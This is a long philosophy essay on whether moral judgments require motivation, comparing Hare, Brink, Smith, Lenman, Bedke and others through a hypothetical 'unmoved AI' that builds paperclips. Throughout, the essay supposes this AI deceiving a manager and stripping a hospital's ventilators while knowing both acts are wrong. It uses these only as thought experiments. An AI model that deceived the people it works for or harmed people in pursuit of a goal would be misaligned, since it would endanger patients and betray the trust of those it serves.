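Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, tries to give Hare a stronger argument in response to what he calls the "shmoralising" objection. If the demand for universal prescriptions comes only from our moral concepts, the objection goes, someone can simply use other concepts. Elstein replies, drawing on Kant, that the demand comes from being an agent at all, so nobody who acts can escape it. If he is right, abstaining is not a stable position for the AI either. But he would have to show that merely planning how to make paperclips commits the planner to prescribing for everyone. A system can be very good at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence, without being the self-governing agent that Kantians have in mind.

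*Moral Thinking* also describes an "archangel", which resembles a superintelligence more closely than any human amoralist does. It has superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, such as partiality to itself. Hare argues that archangels would never disagree in their moral judgments. But Sobel, in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, A Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism*, observes that nothing in the idea of an archangel requires it to make moral judgments of every matter, "or even of any matter". An archangel could therefore apparently abstain from moral judgment altogether. A being without partiality to itself might also care about no one, rather than about everyone equally, as in the case of the paperclip maker, which would melt down its own spare parts as readily as the hospital's.

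Sobel also suggests repairing Hare's theory by treating an "ought" judgment as a command combined with a description, roughly that no archangel would disagree. Hare never adopted this proposal, but if he had, an AI that kept the description and dropped the command would be reporting what archangels would prescribe. Its remark about the manager, "Deceiving her would be wrong", could then be true even if everyone in her society approved of deceiving her. This reading is a much better fit than a report of public opinion for a machine that can answer moral questions nobody has yet settled. However, it works only if archangels who make moral judgments would agree, and Sobel rejects premises of Hare's argument that they would.

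The unmoved AI acts like the amoralist who abstains from making moral judgments, since no moral judgment influences its plans. But it talks differently. Asked about the ventilators, the amoralist would decline to answer or deny that he had any obligation to leave them alone, whereas the AI says that taking them would be wrong. Someone who makes no moral judgments of his own can still report other people's, so Hare can describe the AI as an abstainer who uses moral words in inverted commas. Brink would dispute that the AI uses them that way. He and Hare can agree that an AI that never used moral words, aloud or in its reasoning, would give us no grounds for crediting it with moral judgments.

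### Does sincere assent require motivation?

Hare openly made accepting a command part of the definition of a value judgment. He thought it impossible to "prove or even render plausible" in any other way that people who say "ought" without accepting a command are always using the word in inverted commas. An externalist can reply that Hare has merely reserved the term "value judgment" for judgments that motivate. Hare needs a reason to think that all ordinary moral judgments are of this kind.

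His main reason is that moral judgments guide action. On Rønnow-Rasmussen's reconstruction, moral judgments are mainly for answering the question "What shall I do?", only a sentence that entails a command can answer it, and no set of purely factual statements entails a command. So moral judgments, in their main use, are not purely factual. The weak point is the claim that only a sentence that entails a command can answer the question. Hare knew that facts can affect what people do. He remarks that telling a man a scorpion has just crawled up his trouser leg is a better way to get him to take off his trousers than ordering him to. But he thought that facts guide people only if they happen to have the right desires. Someone who dislikes looking at the sea can sincerely agree that a hotel faces it and not take a room there. Externalists think the same is true of moral judgments, and Rønnow-Rasmussen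 finds no argument in *The Language of Morals* that it is not.

He shares Hare's sense that assent to "I ought" commits a person to act, but he doubts that we need commands to explain it. "I ought to do this" might mean "I have a stronger reason to do this than to avoid it". If having a reason involves wanting something, and wanting is a disposition to act, then anyone for whom the statement is true will tend to act on it. But a person can sincerely believe the statement when it is false. On this analysis, the paperclip maker could sincerely judge that it ought not to deceive the manager and be unmoved, because it was mistaken about its own reasons. Its moral judgment would then be false, and neither Brink nor Hare describes the case that way.

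The philosopher John Searle objected that people can use a sentence to tell someone what to do even if none of its words has an imperative meaning. "Can you reach the salt?" is usually a request, but "can" is not a word for making requests. He also pointed to sentences in which moral words prescribe nothing. The AI prescribes nothing when it reasons that if deceiving the manager is wrong, deceiving her deputy is wrong too, and neither would the nurse if she reasoned the same way. Yet the two seem to mean the same thing by "wrong". Hare answered that we understand such sentences through the simple ones, just as we understand "if you promise" because we know what it is to say "I promise". Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this answer plausible but incomplete. He also thinks the salt example assumes what Searle needs to show, which is that the standard use of an "ought" sentence is to state a fact. Searle's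 objections do not refute Hare, but they make it harder for him to support his view by appealing to the way people talk.

Another of Hare's arguments doesn't mention commands. Burgess-Jackson's *R. M. Hare (Richard Mervyn Hare) An Annotated Bibliography* summarises Hare's essay about a young man who read Camus's *The Stranger* and announced that nothing matters. Hare pointed out that to say something matters is to express concern about it, which involves being disposed to make certain choices. The young man admitted that he was concerned about many things. The argument is persuasive about the word "matters", but an amoralist who says that lying is wrong, and that this doesn't matter to him, can accept everything Hare told the young man.

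Hare also warned that if people came to treat moral judgments as mere descriptions, they could say "Yes, I know it would be wrong: so what?" This describes the unmoved AI well and is a reason to worry about it, but externalists already accept that someone could say this and mean it. G. J. Warnock, quoted in *Is Moral a Dirty Word*, thought a man might sincerely recognise an act as morally right and still feel fully justified in not doing it, because something else was more important to him. Such a man may feel some pull towards the right act, so the example counts only against Hare's claim that moral judgments override everything else. Hare replied that if we tie morality to a fixed content, we may end up with a neatly labelled exhibit in a show-case while the passers-by go on asking how they ought to live.

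The reply draws on what may be Hare's best independent argument. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, Hare cared all his life about whether people from different cultures and generations could communicate about morality. In *The Language of Morals* he imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and looks up their word for "good". The cannibals apply it to bold people who collect a lot of scalps, while the missionary applies it to meek people who collect none. If the word meant only what each side's standards count as good, they would be talking about different things. But they disagree, and Hare explains this by saying that both use the word to commend.

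This supports a link between moral words and motivation, since it is hard to see what else the two sides could have in common. But the link could depend on how speakers generally use a moral word, as community internalists believe, without holding for every speaker. The missionary could still understand the other islanders if one of them called scalp-collectors good but was indifferent to them. Hare would still have to rely on his definition to show that this islander, or an AI that had learned the islanders' language, was not making moral judgments.

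## Smith's reply: the amoralist tries to make moral judgments and fails

Hare's account is a poor fit for an AI that can answer moral questions on which there is no public opinion to report. Michael Smith agrees with Hare that amoralists make no moral judgments, but he doesn't think they have to be reporting anyone else's. In *The Moral Problem*, he says that at best they "try to make moral judgements but fail" (quoted in Millar 2005, *Making Moral Judgements*).

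Someone can fail in this way because she lacks a concept the judgment requires. Suppose a small child has learned to say "It's six o'clock" whenever the hands of the kitchen clock make a vertical line. She isn't judging that it is six, because she has no idea what an hour is, but she isn't reporting that her parents think it is six either. Smith thinks amoralists haven't fully mastered moral words, and that what they lack has to do with motivation.

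### Moved or irrational

Smith's version of conditional internalism, the practicality requirement, holds that if someone judges it right for her to do something in certain circumstances, then either she is motivated to do it in those circumstances or she is practically irrational. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) lists weakness of will, depression, apathy, addiction and compulsion as the kinds of irrationality Smith has in mind. On this view, a severely depressed woman can judge that she ought to help a friend and have no motivation to do so. She understands the judgment, and her depression explains her lack of motivation.

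Smith's analysis of rightness explains why he calls her irrational. He thinks that if it is right for her to help, she has a reason to help, and that she has such a reason if she would want to help were she fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has deliberated until her desires form a coherent whole. So in judging that it is right to help, she believes roughly that she would want to help if she were fully rational. A second woman might believe the same thing about herself and also want to help. Smith says that the second woman's attitudes fit together better, because the first lacks a desire that she believes she would have if her desires were coherent. This is so even if the belief is false.

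Amoralists are not supposed to be depressed, weak-willed or addicted. If they are rational and unmoved, the practicality requirement implies that they have not made a moral judgment, but it doesn't establish whether they are rational. Someone who believed that she would want to help if she were fully rational, and who cheerfully had no such desire, would be as incoherent as the depressed woman. On Smith's own account, she would be making a genuine moral judgment. Millar points out that Smith and Brink therefore agree that people can make moral judgments that leave them completely unmoved, and that, strictly speaking, Smith should side with Brink against Hare on this point. Smith and Brink still disagree about whether anyone could make such a judgment and remain unmoved without being irrational.

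Much then depends on what counts as irrationality. Milevski, in *The challenge of amoralism*, complains that the usual lists of irrational conditions are open-ended and that none of the conditions is easy to define. If internalists counted any condition that stops people from being moved by their moral judgments as irrational, the practicality requirement would be empty, since it would mean only that people are moved by their moral judgments except when they aren't.

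Smith's analysis suggests a way to decide the case of the unmoved AI. We could ask whether it believes that, if it were fully rational, it would want the hospital left alone. If it does, it judges that stripping the hospital is wrong, and its indifference is irrational. But an AI whose desires all serve a single goal might well reply that they are already coherent, and that more thought would only improve its methods of making paperclips. Smith would say it was mistaken, because he holds that fully rational agents would all come to want the same things. Even if it were mistaken, the AI would lack the belief that Smith identifies with a moral judgment. It would correctly call actions "wrong" without thinking that their wrongness had any bearing on what it had reason to do.

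### Colour words without sight

To show that he isn't inventing a special rule about moral words to exclude the amoralist, Smith asks us to imagine a woman who has been blind from birth but can use colour words reliably. She can tell, by some means other than sight, how surfaces reflect light. We might imagine that she wears a glove with a light sensor that buzzes in one pattern for red and another for green.

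The blind woman in Smith's example can tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one, and can name the colour of a shirt that nobody has described to her. The same features of the shirt explain her answer and sighted people's answers, and she is not repeating what they have said. Smith says many theorists would still deny that she has mastered colour words, because they think part of having the concept of red is being able to have the right visual experiences in suitable conditions. He suggests that, similarly, part of having the concept of wrongness is being motivated in suitable conditions.

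An AI could match her in each of these abilities. It can correctly label a described action that nobody has ever judged, as her glove does with the shirt. She can learn enough physics to explain why the tomato is red, and the AI can explain that stripping the hospital is wrong because the patients would suffocate. She knows that nothing can be both red and green all over, and the AI knows that if deceiving the manager is wrong, it can't also be morally required. But the AI has never been even slightly inclined to avoid an action because it was wrong, just as she has never seen red.

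The blind woman clearly lacks the experience of seeing red, but Smith's comparison requires that she also lack the concept, which is harder to establish. How red things look seems central to what redness is, and she doesn't know how they look, which supports his view. But she has many true beliefs that she would express with the word "red", and she can act on them, for example by buying her sister a red scarf. Millar considers the theory that being red is a matter of looking red to normal observers in normal conditions. On that theory, she could judge that a scarf was red by judging how it would look to other people, unless someone who has never seen anything cannot form the idea of a thing looking coloured.

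Esref Armagan, a Turkish artist, is in a situation a little like hers. He was born blind but paints with colour, shadow and perspective. Hayhoe's *How can you paint in colour if you are blind?* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports that he memorises his colours, relies on sighted family and friends to describe things to him, and likens red to the feel of something hot. The article concludes that people born blind can understand colour. Armagan's paintings don't prove this, since he could put red paint in the right places without understanding redness, just as the woman with the glove could. But Smith's argument relies on our being reluctant to say that blind people have colour concepts, and Hayhoe was not reluctant to say so.

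Lenman imagines a similar case about taste, in which alien scientists who do not eat and have never heard of eating happen to study a property that all delicious foods have and no other foods do. He denies that the aliens are making judgments about deliciousness, since they have no idea that the things they study are yummy. This seems right, but these aliens lack any knowledge of eating as well as the ability to taste. If they spent years studying our restaurants and cookery books, they would learn that people enjoy these foods and why a chef might choose one over another. They would still not know what the foods taste like, but it would be much less obvious that they lacked the concept of deliciousness. The unmoved AI resembles these better-informed aliens, because it knows what people use the word "wrong" for and how it affects their decisions.

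Another difficulty is that people often make colour judgments about things they haven't seen. In Millar's example, a man is abroad when his partner phones to say she has painted the bathroom green, and he then tells a friend that his bathroom is green. He has clearly made a colour judgment, though he has never seen the new paint. So colour judgments can't require a visual experience of the thing judged. At most they require the ability to have such experiences, and people who are temporarily blind, or who lose their sight in middle age, don't lose their colour concepts.

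This helps Smith with the depressed woman, who is like someone wearing a blindfold, but it causes him trouble with amoralists who used to care. Svavarsdóttir's Patrick says that he gave up trying to live by moral standards long ago. Eugenie, the Sade character Joyce uses as an example, had a good upbringing and a sensitive conscience before others corrupted her. If a man who goes blind at forty can still judge that his bathroom is green, Patrick and Eugenie should still be able to judge that cruelty is wrong. The comparison would then exclude only amoralists who never cared. Engineers could build one AI that had never cared about right and wrong, and another that cared for a year before they replaced its goal with making paperclips. Both might now say the same things about the hospital and strip it in the same way, but by this comparison only the second would be making moral judgments.

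Smith could reply that Patrick no longer has the ability to be moved, even in suitable conditions. He would then have to say which conditions are suitable. If the conditions for seeing colours include working eyes, both the woman born blind and the man who went blind at forty would see colours in them, and if they don't, neither would. It is similarly unclear whether the conditions for moral motivation include ordinary human concern for others, which would move Patrick and perhaps the AI as well.

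Colour experience and moral motivation also play different parts in judgment. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, argues that responding to something as morally required is not a response in the sense that seeing a colour is. One difference is the order of events. Sighted people usually judge that a tomato is red because it looks red to them. The nurse usually thinks about the patients, concludes that stripping the hospital would be wrong, and is motivated by that conclusion, rather than inferring that it would be wrong from her own reluctance. The blind woman lacks the evidence that sighted people normally use, whereas the AI has the nurse's evidence and lacks only what normally follows from it. Someone who thinks that we detect wrongness through our feelings might resist this contrast, but Smith can't easily do so, because he holds that moral motivation follows from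 moral belief, at least in rational people.

### Albert and the sofas

Smith's comparison works only if moral words, like colour words, require a special kind of response. Bromwich tries to support him with an ordinary word, "sofa", using Burge's case of Albert, who takes sofas for works of art or religious objects. She notes that Burge thought similar cases could be described for knives, rope, boats or bread, so a person can sort things correctly without understanding the word for them even when the word is not a moral one.

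Burge begins with how words get their meanings. Competent speakers think about clear examples of sofas, suggest what sofas are, and answer each other's counterexamples. Eventually they agree that a sofa is a piece of furniture made for sitting on, and this sets the standard for understanding the word. Albert knows this definition and rejects it. He admits that people have sat on some sofas, but he thinks many of our memories of doing so are delusions. If he saw someone sitting on a sofa, he wouldn't conclude that it was something else. Bromwich suggests he might suppose that a mischievous artist had made this one unusually strong. He can therefore keep his theory and still call the same things sofas as everyone else does.

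The argument gives us good reason to doubt that a simple AI classifier understands wrongness, and it doesn't assume that moral judgments motivate. The classifier might attach the label "wrong" to the right descriptions but be unable to say anything about what the label means. The child with the clock is in much the same position.

The unmoved AI does much more than attach labels, and unlike Albert it need not have any false beliefs about morality. It can agree that people ought not to do what is wrong, that they usually deserve blame if they do, and that it would deserve blame itself. It would have to reject the internalist claim that nobody can judge an act wrong without being moved. But while competent speakers agree on what sofas are for, they have not reached agreement on that claim, and specialists in metaethics are divided almost evenly over it. On Burge's account, then, the AI has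 not rejected anything that sets the standard for understanding "wrong". Internalists can answer that competent speakers would agree with them after more reflection, but they would need to show this.

Burge's account may even support the claim that the AI understands the word "wrong". He says that the most competent speakers are those who can draw distinctions, offer counterexamples and put a word's meaning more precisely, in ways that other competent speakers accept on reflection. An AI could do all of this if it wrote better ethics papers than any philosopher. People would begin to defer to it about what "wrong" means, as they now defer to each other, and it would be odd if it had never understood the word.

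Someone can also misunderstand a concept and still make judgments with it. When Albert says that sofas are works of art, he is wrong about sofas. Burge supposes that experiments could convince him that he is mistaken, which makes sense only if he and we are talking about the same things. And if Albert says there is a sofa in the hall, most people would believe him. So even if the AI partly misunderstands wrongness, it might still judge that stripping the hospital was wrong.

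Bromwich partly anticipates this objection. She grants that people can make moral judgments whose content is not clear to them. On Smith's analysis, for example, someone may judge an act right without realising that she is thinking about what she would want if she were fully rational. Bromwich insists on full understanding only because externalists need an example of someone who has it. If an amoralist misunderstood morality in any way, the misunderstanding could explain why she was unmoved. Requiring full understanding is fair, but the unmoved AI seems to have it, unless being unmoved is itself a misunderstanding.

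### Is anything missing from what the AI knows?

Externalists say the AI knows everything the nurse knows about right and wrong and lacks only a desire. A man who doesn't care about his health can know that smoking is unhealthy, and nobody would say he lacked the concept of health. If the AI lacked a concept, we might expect to find some question about wrongness that it couldn't answer. The blind woman can't say what red looks like, except by repeating what others have told her. A similar question for the AI is hard to think of. We could ask how it feels to be horrified by cruelty, but even the nurse need not feel horror every time she judges something wrong.

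Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, gives externalists some support from the philosophy of language. He argues that we should assume moral words work like other words until someone shows that they don't. One of his reasons is that we combine them freely with other kinds of words, as in "Four good nurses helped", and a sentence's meaning has to come from the meanings of its parts. He is defending moral realism, and doesn't claim that this settles what moral understanding involves. But if people can understand "four" and "nurse" without having any particular desire, anyone who thinks "wrong" is different should have to explain why.

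Williamson also observes that someone might learn the words "furze" and "gorse" at different times of year and not realise that they name the same plant. Two words can therefore refer to the same thing and still play different roles in a person's thinking. Similarly, the AI and the nurse might use "wrong" for the same property even if the word plays a different role in the AI's plans. Smith could still be right that the AI lacks the nurse's concept, but the AI's remarks about the hospital would be true, and they would be about wrongness rather than public opinion.

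Internalists do have explanations. Noncognitivists can say that moral judgments are more like desires than beliefs. Cognitivists who reject the Humean theory can say, as Bromwich mentions, that moral beliefs motivate by themselves, so an AI that isn't motivated doesn't have them. Neither explanation simply assumes internalism, although each relies on another disputed view. Smith can't use either because he is a cognitivist who accepts the Humean theory.

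Strandberg describes a different explanation, which would reconcile Smith's commitments more easily. On this explanation, we simply don't call a belief a moral judgment unless motivation accompanies it. The nurse and the AI could then believe the same thing about the hospital, but we would call only the nurse's belief a moral judgment. Externalists could accept this by changing only how they use the term. Strandberg thinks it explains the practicality requirement poorly, because something about what people believe when they make moral judgments should explain why they will be motivated if they are rational.

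Smith therefore has to rely on his analysis of rightness. If it is correct, an AI that sees no connection between wrongness and what it would rationally want lacks a belief as well as a desire, and externalists are wrong to say that it knows everything the nurse knows. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still maintains that moral judgment has some necessary connection to motivation. But he no longer thinks that philosophers who analyse moral concepts differently must be wrong about the concepts they use, and he allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he once imagined. If some people's concept of wrongness has no connection with what they would rationally want, then an AI that shares their concept can make the same moral judgments they do.

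Smith now claims that moral concepts, as he understands them, are available to anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world. A superintelligence presumably could. If so, the unmoved AI could acquire Smith's concept of wrongness alongside any other it had, and ask whether stripping the hospital was wrong in that sense. If the AI concluded that it was, the practicality requirement would imply that the AI was either motivated to stop or irrational.

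### Who begs the question?

Smith accuses Brink of assuming what he needs to prove, namely that someone can master moral words without being motivated. Millar thinks this is too harsh, because the amoralist example is supposed to persuade people whatever they already believe about moral motivation. But few people approach it without such a belief. Smith can't object that Brink's intuition is unfair and then rely on the blind woman, since that comparison helps him only if we already think that mastering moral words requires motivation in the way that mastering colour words requires sight. He recognises that such examples are inconclusive, and goes on to argue against externalism with the fetishism objection.

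Milevski tries to show that the amoralist is impossible without assuming internalism. He starts from the plausible principle that nobody can sincerely assert a moral judgment without accepting it. He imagines that Peter convinces Michael that eating animal products is wrong. Michael replies that the evidence has persuaded him that he should stop, but has given him no motivation to stop. Milevski thinks most of us would find this very puzzling. He concludes that if the evidence is good enough for Michael to accept the judgment, either it also gives him some motivation or he must admit that he doesn't really accept the judgment.

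Externalists will object that this second principle just restates internalism. Evidence about how animals suffer can show that eating them is wrong, but the two sides disagree about whether it must also motivate Michael. Milevski replies that externalists have no independent reason to think that people ever accept moral judgments without being motivated, since it is hard to establish that a person has no motivation at all. But that difficulty doesn't show that a human amoralist is impossible. Our expectation that human beings care about suffering can also explain why Michael puzzles us, since few of us would be puzzled if the paperclip maker gave the same reply.

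Of these arguments, only Bromwich's clearly avoids assuming its conclusion, and it establishes the least. The externalist has a slight advantage, because the unmoved AI has everything we normally look for in someone who understands a word, and Smith's reason for also requiring motivation comes from a disputed analysis of rightness. Without that analysis, the AI's indifference to the hospital is poor evidence that it doesn't know what "wrong" means.

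## Whose morality would the AI be reporting?

If the unmoved AI uses "wrong" in inverted commas, as Hare thought amoralists do, it must be reporting somebody's standards, most obviously those of the people around it. Externalists who follow Brink object that an amoralist may reject those standards. For example, a woman in a slave-owning town might say that slavery is wrong and buy slaves anyway because they are cheap. She knows that all her neighbours think slavery is all right, so she can't be reporting their standards when she calls it wrong.

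Lenman answers that an atheist may think he interprets Scripture better than believers do, and may be right. The atheist might say that a passage forbids lending at interest even if every believer he knows reads it differently. He would be describing what their religion commands, with no intention of obeying it. Similarly, the woman may be telling her neighbours what their moral code implies. They believe that nobody may treat an innocent person as a thing, and she sees that this rules out slavery.

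Lenman admits that this works only if the amoralist's departures from common opinion are fairly minor. If nearly all her verdicts clashed with everyone else's, we would stop understanding what she meant by "wrong". He thinks this limit is evidence for internalism. A believer can hold very strange religious views (Lenman's example is that the gods are a gang of malevolent tadpoles), but if he offered them as an interpretation of St Paul, he would baffle everyone. People have more freedom in forming their own views than in reporting other people's. Lenman finds that strange moral verdicts stop making sense sooner coming from an amoralist than from someone who lives by them, as we would expect if the amoralist is only reporting other people's views.

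But how well we understand a strange verdict also depends on the reasons given for it. Suppose a superintelligence disagreed with common opinion on hundreds of moral questions and explained each disagreement well enough to change people's minds. We would then understand its verdicts, even if it didn't care about any of them.

### Sixty disagreements

In an invented example, 320 of 1,000 actions are wrong and, for simplicity, people agree with each other about every action. They call 300 of the actions wrong, and 280 of those are in fact wrong.

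| | People call it wrong | People don't call it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong | 280 | 40 |
| It isn't wrong | 20 | 660 |

The unmoved AI sorts all 1,000 actions correctly, so it disagrees with people on 60 of them. It condemns 40 that people accept and accepts 20 that they condemn.

If the AI's verdicts are reports of what people currently think, all 60 are false and the other 940 are right. A superintelligence could easily do better. It would list the correct 300 actions if we asked which ones people call wrong, but 320 if we asked which ones are wrong. This difference is good evidence that it doesn't use "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong".

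Lenman's atheist suggests that the AI might instead be predicting what people would say after reflection. Perhaps 45 of the 60 disagreements exist because people have missed some fact or applied their own principles inconsistently. They might accept a certain way of making matches, for example, only because they have never seen what the phosphorus does to the workers' jaws. In the other 15 cases, the principles themselves are at fault. People are sure, for instance, that the suffering of certain animals doesn't count, and thinking about it only makes them surer. As predictions, 45 of the AI's verdicts would then be true and 15 false, and the AI would know those 15 were false because it can foresee where people's thinking will lead them.

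We could avoid the false predictions by supposing that the reflection continues until people have corrected their principles too. Ronald Milo has a similar idea, that amoralists judge what is good from "the moral point of view", and Lenman asks whose point of view this is. If it belongs to the conventionally good person, the amoralist is still reporting convention. If it belongs to the person who really is good, we need to know what the amoralist means by "good". Similarly, if people have reflected enough only when they have reached the truth about right and wrong, the AI needs some idea of that truth to make its prediction. We could follow Smith and speak instead of what people would want if they were fully rational, but on his analysis a belief about that is already a moral judgment.

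Finally, the 60 verdicts may be true moral beliefs, in which case people are mistaken about those actions. This explains all 1,000 verdicts in the same way, and is what we would normally say about an expert who disagreed with the public and was right. It is a serious problem for the claim that the AI is only reporting other people's opinions. The problem is rarely so obvious with human amoralists, because we seldom have reason to think that they know more about ethics than everyone else. This explanation doesn't refute Smith, however, who could compare the AI to his blind woman. She might use her instrument to correct sighted people about the colour of a shirt they had seen in bad light, and he would still deny that she had the concept of red.

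### A planet of moral scientists

Lenman also argues against Brink by asking us to suppose that externalism is true and to imagine a planet called Amorality, whose inhabitants are much better than we are at discovering moral facts. Its universities have morality departments, where "moral scientists" detect and record these facts. The inhabitants find the results interesting, as some of us find pure mathematics interesting, but the results never change anyone's desires or behaviour. Lenman allows that the inhabitants might be model citizens, as long as morality is not what motivates them.

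He thinks the story is preposterous. If one person can know the moral facts and not care, it is hard to see why a whole planet couldn't, so an externalist should find nothing wrong with the story. Internalists can explain what is wrong with it. On their view, an amoralist who says "good" means "what other people call good", and not everyone can mean that. If everyone on Amorality did, each inhabitant would be reporting other people's reports of other people's reports, and so on forever, and nobody would ever have made their own judgment that something was good.

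Lenman compares this to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which entrants rank photographs of women and win by matching the ranking the other entrants choose. Real entrants can do this because they start with an ordinary idea of beauty. If the contest were the only use anyone had for the word "beauty", they wouldn't know what to look for. Inverted-commas judgments are similarly parasitic on the judgments of people who mean what they say, and there are no such people on Amorality.

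The regress begins only if the moral scientists are reporting each other's opinions. Brink would say they are reporting moral facts, as astronomers report facts about stars. Lenman therefore needs a further argument, and he asks what the scientists believe when they believe that something is good. An externalist might answer that goodness is a property we can describe without moral words, such as relieving suffering. If "good" just means "relieves suffering", the scientists can understand it, but we hardly need the word, and it is puzzling that people care so much about what is good. If "good" means something else but refers to the same property, as "water" and "H2O" refer to the same stuff, the externalist has to say what else it means without mentioning motivation. Lenman says nobody has done this plausibly.

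Lenman's alien food scientists, who have never heard of eating, work in other laboratories on the same planet as his moral scientists. He adds that if their results reached Earth, our chefs would be very excited. We might say that the aliens had been studying deliciousness all along, but only because we know how the foods taste to us. Similarly, he thinks that if we read the moral scientists' findings and took them very seriously, it would be our own concern that connected those findings with goodness.

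Milo had speculated that people might consult an amoralist as an expert on moral questions that did not move her. Anyone who asked the unmoved AI for moral advice would be consulting it in this way. On Lenman's view, the AI could give excellent advice without making a moral judgment, just as the aliens could improve our cooking without any idea of what is delicious.

### Does the planet tell us about a single amoralist?

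Even if the planet Amorality is impossible, one amoralist living among people who care about morality might be possible. Bedke (2008), in *Moral judgment purposivism*, argues that Lenman gives too little reason to move from the planet to the individual. Perhaps an amoralist's words would mean nothing if nobody had ever cared about morality, but it doesn't follow that they mean nothing, or something different, when she learns them from people who do care. Bedke also thinks Lenman has changed the subject. Internalists and externalists are supposed to be arguing about whether a judgment with an agreed content must motivate, whereas Lenman objects that the judgments on Amorality have no content.

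Joshua Gert and Alfred Mele tried to describe a more believable planet of amoralists. Bedke reports that the inhabitants of their planet, Alpha, have a strong genetic tendency to acquire a desire to do whatever they morally ought to do. A worldwide catastrophe then leaves them all so listless that their moral judgments no longer move them. It seems natural to say that they still judge that they ought to feed their children but can't bring themselves to. If so, moral judgment doesn't require anyone to be morally motivated at the time. But the people of Alpha used to care, and Bedke suspects that if the listlessness lasted long enough, we would become less willing to call their judgments moral.

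Externalists can also try to explain why Amorality seems silly. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, report Svavarsdóttir's suggestion that amoralists puzzle us because we expect anyone who bothers to make moral judgments to have some commitment to morality. If we learn that they make these judgments for another reason, we should be less puzzled. Lenman gives his scientists only curiosity as a reason, and it is odd that a planet would fund departments to satisfy it. A machine can have a much better reason. If the paperclip maker sold moral advice to buy wire, being good at ethics would help it make more paperclips.

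Brink's appeal to human nature could also explain why a planet of human amoralists seems absurd, though Lenman objects that it would make a single human amoralist seem absurd too. The objection doesn't apply if the planet's inhabitants are instead computers that once sold moral advice, because then neither the planet nor any one of them seems especially absurd, and Brink has no absurdity to explain away.

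### Machines that learned the words from us

Bedke's own example is closer to an AI than Lenman's is. He imagines a distant community, Amoralsville, ruled by a dictator who severely punishes behaviour that mostly happens to be what we would call wrong. The residents keep their contracts and help each other because they fear him. They have no moral words until they pick up our radio broadcasts and learn to apply "right" and "wrong" correctly. Talking this way becomes a fad, but they give no weight to what they call wrong when deciding what to do, and they go on acting purely out of self-interest.

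The residents of Amoralsville learned their moral words from us, so the words have content and Lenman's complaint about Amorality doesn't apply. Bedke still finds it intuitive that they make no moral judgments, because moral talk guides action and theirs never has. He concludes that moral judgment can occur only in a community where it is, or once was, linked in some way to motivation.

An AI that learned moral words from human writing is in much the same position. It can use them correctly, but it may never have acted on one. If Bedke is right about Amoralsville, a planet populated only by such machines would contain no moral judgments. But his intuition is less secure than he suggests, because he describes the residents' moral talk as a fad, which makes it sound like a game. If the residents argued about euthanasia for years, changed their minds when someone found a better argument, and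 noticed mistakes in our broadcasts, it would be harder to deny that they had views about it, even if they would all have done whatever the dictator wanted.

Bedke proposes that a mental state is a moral judgment only if one of its purposes is to motivate the person who has it. He means biological purposes. A heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood helped hearts persist through evolution, and a diseased heart still has that purpose. In the same way, a human amoralist's judgment is supposed to motivate her even though it doesn't.

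Training might also give a machine's states purposes. Suppose engineers rewarded one AI for acting on its moral verdicts, and a fault later stopped those verdicts from affecting its plans. The verdicts would still have the purpose of motivating the AI, even though they failed to do so, and would apparently count as moral judgments. A second AI might have acquired its moral knowledge only because that helped it predict what people would write next. Its verdicts would never have had the purpose of motivating it, so on Bedke's view they would not be moral judgments, even if the two machines were now exactly alike.

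If human beings died out and left such machines running, the machines could still make inverted-commas judgments. They could report what people used to call wrong, just as a historian can say which acts the Romans thought would offend the gods, although nobody now worships those gods. Even if the machines trained new machines on their own writing, and those trained others, the chain of reports would lead back to people who had cared. Lenman's regress starts only if there were never any such people.

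But the machines would soon face questions on which people had no opinion. Suppose two of them asked whether it would be wrong to merge a third machine's memories with their own without its consent. On Lenman's account, they could only ask what the old human code implies. Sometimes it would imply nothing definite, and they would have nothing to report. On Brink's account, they would be asking the same question about wrongness that they asked when humans were alive, and the answer would not depend on the human code.

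### The judge's community

Community internalism is a compromise that lets a single amoralist make moral judgments if she lives among people whose own judgments move them. Björklund and colleagues describe James Dreier's version, on which someone can make a moral judgment without being moved by it only if she was morally motivated in the past or belongs to a practice in which moral judgments often motivate people. Dreier supports this link between judgment and motivation with an imaginary community of "Sadists". They have a word that they apply to the acts we call right, such as helping people and keeping promises, but these acts repel them. He thinks that when they apply this word to an act of helping, they clearly don't believe that helping is right.

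Tresan (2008), in *Metaethical Internalism*, explains how such a link could be necessary without making moral beliefs psychologically peculiar. Parents necessarily have children because we don't call people parents unless they do, yet any of those people might have remained childless. Tresan suggests that we similarly don't call a belief moral unless it has the right connection to people's attitudes. The belief itself might have no more power to motivate than a belief about the mass of a rock.

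He adds that the connection might hold for a community rather than for each person. Nothing would be money if nobody ever exchanged it for anything, but a banknote that a shopkeeper frames and never spends is still money. Similarly, Tresan says, there can be amoralists as long as there are also some moralists. The unmoved AI's belief that stripping the hospital is wrong would be like the framed banknote. It would not motivate the AI, but it would still be a moral belief because similar beliefs guide the nurse and most other people.

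This view has the odd consequence, which Tresan accepts, that a moral belief might not have been a moral belief. The object in your driveway is a car only because of what people intend to do with it. The same lump of metal, formed by chance in a world without minds, would not have been a car. But the consequence is stranger for a machine that outlives us. If moral beliefs need a living community that cares, the AI's belief about the hospital might stop being a moral belief when the last human died, although nothing in the AI had changed. Dreier's version avoids this result if a past practice is enough.

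Community internalists also have to say who belongs to the community. The AI learned its moral words from human writing, but that may not be enough, since the residents of Amoralsville learned theirs from human broadcasts and Bedke treats them as a separate community. Community internalists could plausibly require that members be able to influence each other. People who talk to an AI can object to its verdicts, it can answer them, and each side can change the other's mind. A paperclip maker that had read every book but never spoken to anyone would be much more like Amoralsville. It might then lack moral beliefs that an otherwise identical machine had, only because the other machine talked with people.

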